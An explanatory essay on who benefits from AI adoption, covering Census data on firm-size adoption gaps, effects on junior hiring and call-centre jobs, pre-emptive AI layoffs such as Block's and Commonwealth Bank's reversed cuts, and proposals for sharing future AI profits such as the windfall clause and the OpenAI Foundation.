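Using today's AI benefits a narrower group than preparing for transformative AI. Suppose an AI claims assistant cuts an insurer's cost of settling a claim from $50 to $30. If several rivals buy the same assistant, competition will probably turn most of the $20 saving into lower premiums, and customers will gain fairly soon. If no rival has it, the insurer's owners can keep the saving. Staff gain only if they can bargain for a share, or if lower premiums bring in enough business to create more work.

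Frontier development mostly benefits the developer's owners. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company, a charitable foundation owned 26 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Customers also gain, as long as developers compete to sell similar models.

Preparing for transformative AI favours large organisations because much of the cost is the same whatever the organisation's size. If an insurer spends $200,000 building a set of test cases, that adds $20 to the cost of each claim in the first year if it handles 10,000 claims that year, and 20 cents if it handles a million.

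### Large firms are pulling ahead

The best data on which American firms use AI come from about 117,000 businesses that answered a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found a J-shaped pattern by size, with the highest use among firms with 250 or more employees. The 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers. Between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it.

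The gap in AI use between larger and smaller firms seems to be growing. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By then, 37 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer.

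Most firms that use AI do so in only a few parts of the business. Bonney and colleagues report that 52 per cent of firms that use AI apply it in sales and marketing and 41 per cent in IT, while production and distribution are among the least common uses. This limits what customers have gained so far, because AI that writes a furniture maker's advertisements does little to reduce the cost of making a table.

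Firms that use AI more widely perform better commercially, but successful firms can afford to experiment more, so AI may not be the cause. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted replied.

Small firms may also find it harder to survive the early losses. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, and found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits before it raised them. It also led firms to shed workers. Older businesses bore most of the losses, and firms with growth-focused strategies lost less.

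### Whether growth is better than cutting costs

*The AI Value Levers*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that growth strategies are better for both owners and workers, which would mean managers do not have to choose between the two groups. Its author interviewed 30 executives about 22 applications of generative AI that they believed had helped their businesses, and sorted the applications by how they created value.

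| Source of value | Share of the 22 applications |
|---|---|
| Less human work for the same output | 91% |
| Faster completion | 64% |
| Better quality | 41% |
| Growth without a matching rise in staff or other inputs | 36% |
| New products or abilities | 36% |
| Better decisions | 9% |

The categories overlap, so an application that saves labour may also improve quality. Saving labour doesn't necessarily mean cutting jobs. Gilead Sciences, a drug company, expects its medical writers to use the time they save to work with other teams.

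The report concludes that firms concentrate too much on saving labour and would do better to pursue growth. The interviews cannot establish this, because the author chose executives from a personal network, asked about successes, collected no financial results and had no comparison group of firms that had mainly cut costs. The claim that growth strategies perform better comes from other research, mainly a 2024 study of about 2,000 companies by Babina and colleagues. It found that companies that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster in sales and employment, apparently because they developed new products. That period ended before ChatGPT, and companies that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI.

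A growth strategy can also move the loss to workers outside the company. Novo Nordisk, another drug company, used the time AI saved its writers to take back work from outside agencies. Aprio, an accounting firm, plans to expand without adding people, which protects its current employees but offers little to job seekers.

Estimates of how common each strategy is vary with who is surveyed. In a Goldman Sachs survey of its bankers, 47 per cent said their clients used AI mostly to raise productivity and revenue, and only a fifth said clients used it mostly to cut costs (Fortune, 2025). EY (2025) surveyed 500 senior decision-makers in the United States. Among those whose organisations had gained productivity from AI, 17 per cent said the gains had led to fewer staff, while 42 per cent said they had reinvested the gains in developing new AI capabilities, 41 per cent in strengthening cybersecurity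 and 38 per cent in training employees. If these answers are accurate, present use of AI is already funding some preparation. But executives have good reason to prefer reporting reinvestment to reporting layoffs, and EY sells advice on AI.

Taxes may push firms towards replacing workers. The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, cited in the Belfer report, point out that the US taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to do their work. A 2025 law widened the difference by letting firms deduct the full cost of AI hardware immediately. The economists propose equal marginal tax rates on both, so that firms could still automate where AI is actually better or cheaper.

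### The workers firms do not hire

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that AI had reduced employment at only 2 per cent of firms in the Census Bureau data, and that 66 per cent of firms that used AI did so solely to help people with tasks. However, firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in reorganising their operations around it, were more likely to have reduced employment. A firm preparing for better models would make much of the same investment, so preparing may be riskier for workers than buying a few chatbot licences.

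A firm can also employ fewer people without dismissing anyone. Suppose a company of 100 people normally replaces the 15 who leave each year, but this year replaces only ten. It announces no layoffs, and the five people it would have hired never learn that they missed out on a job because of AI.

Columbia Business School's *Mixed Signals* (2026) summarises research by Wei Cai and three co-authors, who used job advertisements from more than 60,000 employer websites to compare large American companies before and after ChatGPT's release. Weekly advertisements at the companies most exposed to generative AI fell by as much as 18.9 per cent. Most of the drop was in openings for junior analysts, administrators and other lower-level office workers, while demand rose for senior technical and managerial staff. Companies that were financially stronger and better prepared for digital technology changed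 their hiring the most.

In Glassdoor reviews, employees' approval of chief executives fell, most sharply among junior staff, and reviewers complained more about job insecurity and secretive management. The researchers also followed 15.8 million people who changed jobs. Those in vulnerable roles were more likely to move into AI-related work or safer occupations, but women were significantly less likely than men to do either.

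The 18.9 per cent fall is the largest, not the average, and one advertisement may lead to several hires or none. Rising interest rates could explain part of this fall, as they could the fall in investment at exposed firms. Newer figures on hiring are mixed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing American hiring without raising unemployment. But professional and business services added about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs added across the economy in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026).

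#### Call centres

The clearest decline is in call centres, which have long given people in poorer countries a way into office work. The number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising in each of the previous 62.

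The number of better office jobs is still growing in the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, but few call-centre workers get them. Only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. If a bank in London replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the bank's customers and shareholders may gain, while the workers who lose their jobs have no vote on how Britain taxes the bank.

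Revelio notes that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots, which does not prove that chatbots caused it. AI can also bring work to poorer countries. Emma Harrington, a University of Virginia economist quoted in Fortune, thinks AI could make it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. An earlier translation tool raised international exports on eBay by 17.5 per cent. The falling worldwide total suggests that any gain has not yet made up for the jobs lost.

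### Job cuts made in advance

Some companies lay people off because of what they expect AI to do. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced about 4,000 layoffs, nearly half the workforce. He said he could either cut gradually as AI changed the company's work or act at once. *The AI Value Levers* treats the layoffs as a clear case of cutting jobs in advance.

Other companies plan smaller cuts. Baslandze and colleagues, who found little revenue gain from AI at most firms, also asked finance chiefs about jobs. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reports that 44 per cent planned some AI-related cuts in 2026. Across the American economy, this would come to about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4 per cent of all jobs. The "9x" in the title compares that estimate with the 55,000 layoffs that employers publicly attributed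 to AI in 2025. The comparison is poor because the finance chiefs' plans may include cuts that employers would not announce or blame on AI.

McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 per cent of respondents to the firm's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14 per cent of the next year's respondents reported a reduction. Now 39 per cent expect a reduction in the coming year. If the ratio of reported to expected reductions stayed the same, about 17 per cent would report one next year, though better AI models could change that ratio.

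Companies also cut staff without knowing whether their AI works. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent reported cutting staff, whether or not the technology was producing a return, according to Fortune (2026). Some may have wanted to make the cuts anyway and found AI a convenient explanation.

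Shareholders do not reliably benefit when companies announce AI layoffs. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. Block's share price jumped, but the average return on announcements of AI layoffs was close to zero. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after such announcements, and firms whose staff viewed AI more favourably were more productive. Ma concludes that layoffs undermine the gains from AI by frightening the people who have to use it. That is plausible, but bad management could also cause both unhappy employees and low productivity.

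#### A bank that changed its mind

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank had claimed that the bot was reducing the number of calls, but staff told the union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

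In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It told Information Age that it had not adequately considered all the relevant facts and that the 45 roles "were not redundant". Employees could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union said some had worked there for decades and had spent weeks fearing they could not pay their bills. The bank would have found the mistake before giving anyone notice if it had checked a few months of call records.

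Such mistakes can be much more expensive when the missing knowledge is harder to replace. Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, some of them former employees, to train younger staff and reprogram ineffective AI tools. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year. Ford had not dismissed these engineers to make way for AI, and AI did not cause all its recalls. But the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to what its most experienced engineers knew, which is knowledge a firm can lose quickly through layoffs.

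#### Who bears the loss

In an invented example, a company dismisses 50 people who each earn $60,000 a year, and pays each $15,000 in severance. The AI that replaces them costs $500,000 a year. If the AI works, the company saves $1.75 million in the first year. If it fails, the company hires 50 people after six months and spends $15,000 on recruiting and training each one. By then it has saved $1.5 million in wages but spent $1.75 million on severance, six months of the AI, and hiring, so it loses $250,000.

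Suppose the dismissed workers take six months to find similar jobs. They lose $1.5 million in wages and receive $750,000. Whether or not the AI works, they are $750,000 worse off in total, which is three times what the company loses if the AI fails.

| | AI works | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Company | +$1.75m | −$0.25m |
| Dismissed workers | −$0.75m | −$0.75m |
| Both together | +$1.00m | −$1.00m |

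If the company counts only its own first-year results, it should go ahead when the chance of success is above 12.5 per cent, but the threshold rises to 50 per cent if it also counts the workers' losses. The example leaves out longer phone waits for customers, overtime for colleagues and savings in later years. Higher severance pay would make the company more careful, because it would bear more of the loss if it was wrong. A strong union, like the one Commonwealth Bank faced, would also make it more careful.

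### Four ways to share later gains

If AI eventually took over most work, severance pay and retraining would help little, and people would need some claim on the profits. There are several proposals for giving them one.

| Scheme | Who is bound | What triggers payment | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Yes, if the contract is well drafted |
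| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI and its foundation | Share sales or dividends, with extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold | State attorneys general can enforce the agreements and charity law |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders personally | Their own decision to give | Probably not until they transfer the money |
| Public wealth fund | The government that creates it | Returns on the fund's investments | Yes, but later governments can change the law |

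#### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extreme profits, well before they are likely to earn them. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It would then owe 1 per cent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of the next slice up to 10 per cent, and half of everything above that.

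In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. If this were shared equally among ten billion people, each would get $49 a year. The money would do far more good if it went mainly to people who had lost their jobs.

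O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows such a promise because directors have wide freedom to make donations they believe will benefit the company, and courts judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. A company with a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 would face an expected cost today of only $649 million. They compare the promise with share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then and later earned him more than $5 billion.

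Short timelines weaken this argument. If the same payments might begin in five years, a 1 per cent chance of owing them would cost about $33 billion at the same 10 per cent discount rate. Directors would have more trouble justifying that to shareholders, and few would volunteer.

The clause also depends on profit, which companies can influence. A developer that spends all its revenue on chips and research may report little profit for years, however powerful it becomes. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies could use loopholes and accounting tricks, and say that careful drafting can solve only part of the problem. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority, and it can send money abroad, which would matter to the call-centre workers in Manila. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds another reason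 to share profits, which is that AI models depend on centuries of human work in their training data.

#### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its share of the company, so it does not need to wait for extreme profits. OpenAI valued the 26 per cent stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation will also receive significant additional shares. On the shortest timelines, the 15-year mark would come more than a decade after transformative AI arrives.

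The agreements behind this arrangement have some legal force. The California Attorney General signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that Delaware would not object to the new structure. California secured OpenAI's commitment to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. But members of the public have no right to a payment. The foundation decides when to sell shares and what to fund, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they may hesitate to do anything that would lower the share price.

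Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit gave up a financial interest worth hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than it received. Under the old structure, OpenAI capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps. If the caps totalled $1 trillion and the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had nothing under the old rules and $130 billion under the new ones. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the extra shares brought. The restructuring therefore gave the nonprofit more in ordinary circumstances but much less if AI becomes enormously profitable, which is when the public would most need a share.

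#### Founders' pledges and public funds

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge does not bind Anthropic's other shareholders. Courts rarely enforce a general intention to give to charity, so the pledge becomes secure only when the founders irrevocably transfer shares or money. Even then, the donors generally choose the causes.

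A public wealth fund would make citizens part-owners. Alaska has run one since the 1970s, using part of the state's oil income, and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. A government that sets up an AI fund should expect similar pressure on its budget.

The size of the dividend depends on how the fund gets its shares. If a government buys them at the market price, taxpayers pay for the gains that investors already expect and profit only from any further rise. If it takes shares as a tax, existing owners bear the cost. A fund with 5 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, paying out 4 per cent a year, would give each of 340 million Americans about $6. A dividend of $300 would require the company to be worth about $50 trillion.

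### Early use or later transfers

The best argument for spreading AI widely now is that people do not have to trust anyone to pay them later. A customer who gets a cheaper insurance policy has already benefited. Workers who use AI may also become more productive while employers still need them, which gives them bargaining power. Fortune cites research in which AI raised productivity per hour by an average of 14 per cent. Later payments, by contrast, depend on wealthy companies and future governments keeping their word, and OpenAI changed its own arrangement before any large profits had arrived.

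Although AI is widely available, it is not widely used. Large firms use it more than small ones, and people who never get a first office job cannot learn to use it there. Governments could narrow the gap between firms by helping small ones prepare to use AI. The gap in training is harder to close, because a firm that trains junior staff bears the cost, while their next employer may get much of the benefit.

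Early gains would also be far too small to replace wages. Suppose lower prices save a household $500 a year for ten years, and then AI takes over a job that paid $40,000 a year. The household has saved $5,000, or about six and a half weeks' pay. Without the job, its income would depend on what it owned or what others gave it, which is why people in Maresca's model compete to own capital before transformative AI arrives. Customers' payments for today's AI also help developers build the systems that could make those customers' work unnecessary.

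The choice therefore depends on how long human work stays valuable. If Narayanan is right that people will keep the essential work of connecting tasks, wages and prices can keep spreading the gains, and money for small firms and junior workers would probably do more good than a fund that depends on extreme profits. If AI can soon do nearly all work, ownership and transfers matter far more. Governments can expand training at any time, but companies have less reason to promise to share extreme profits once they expect to earn them.
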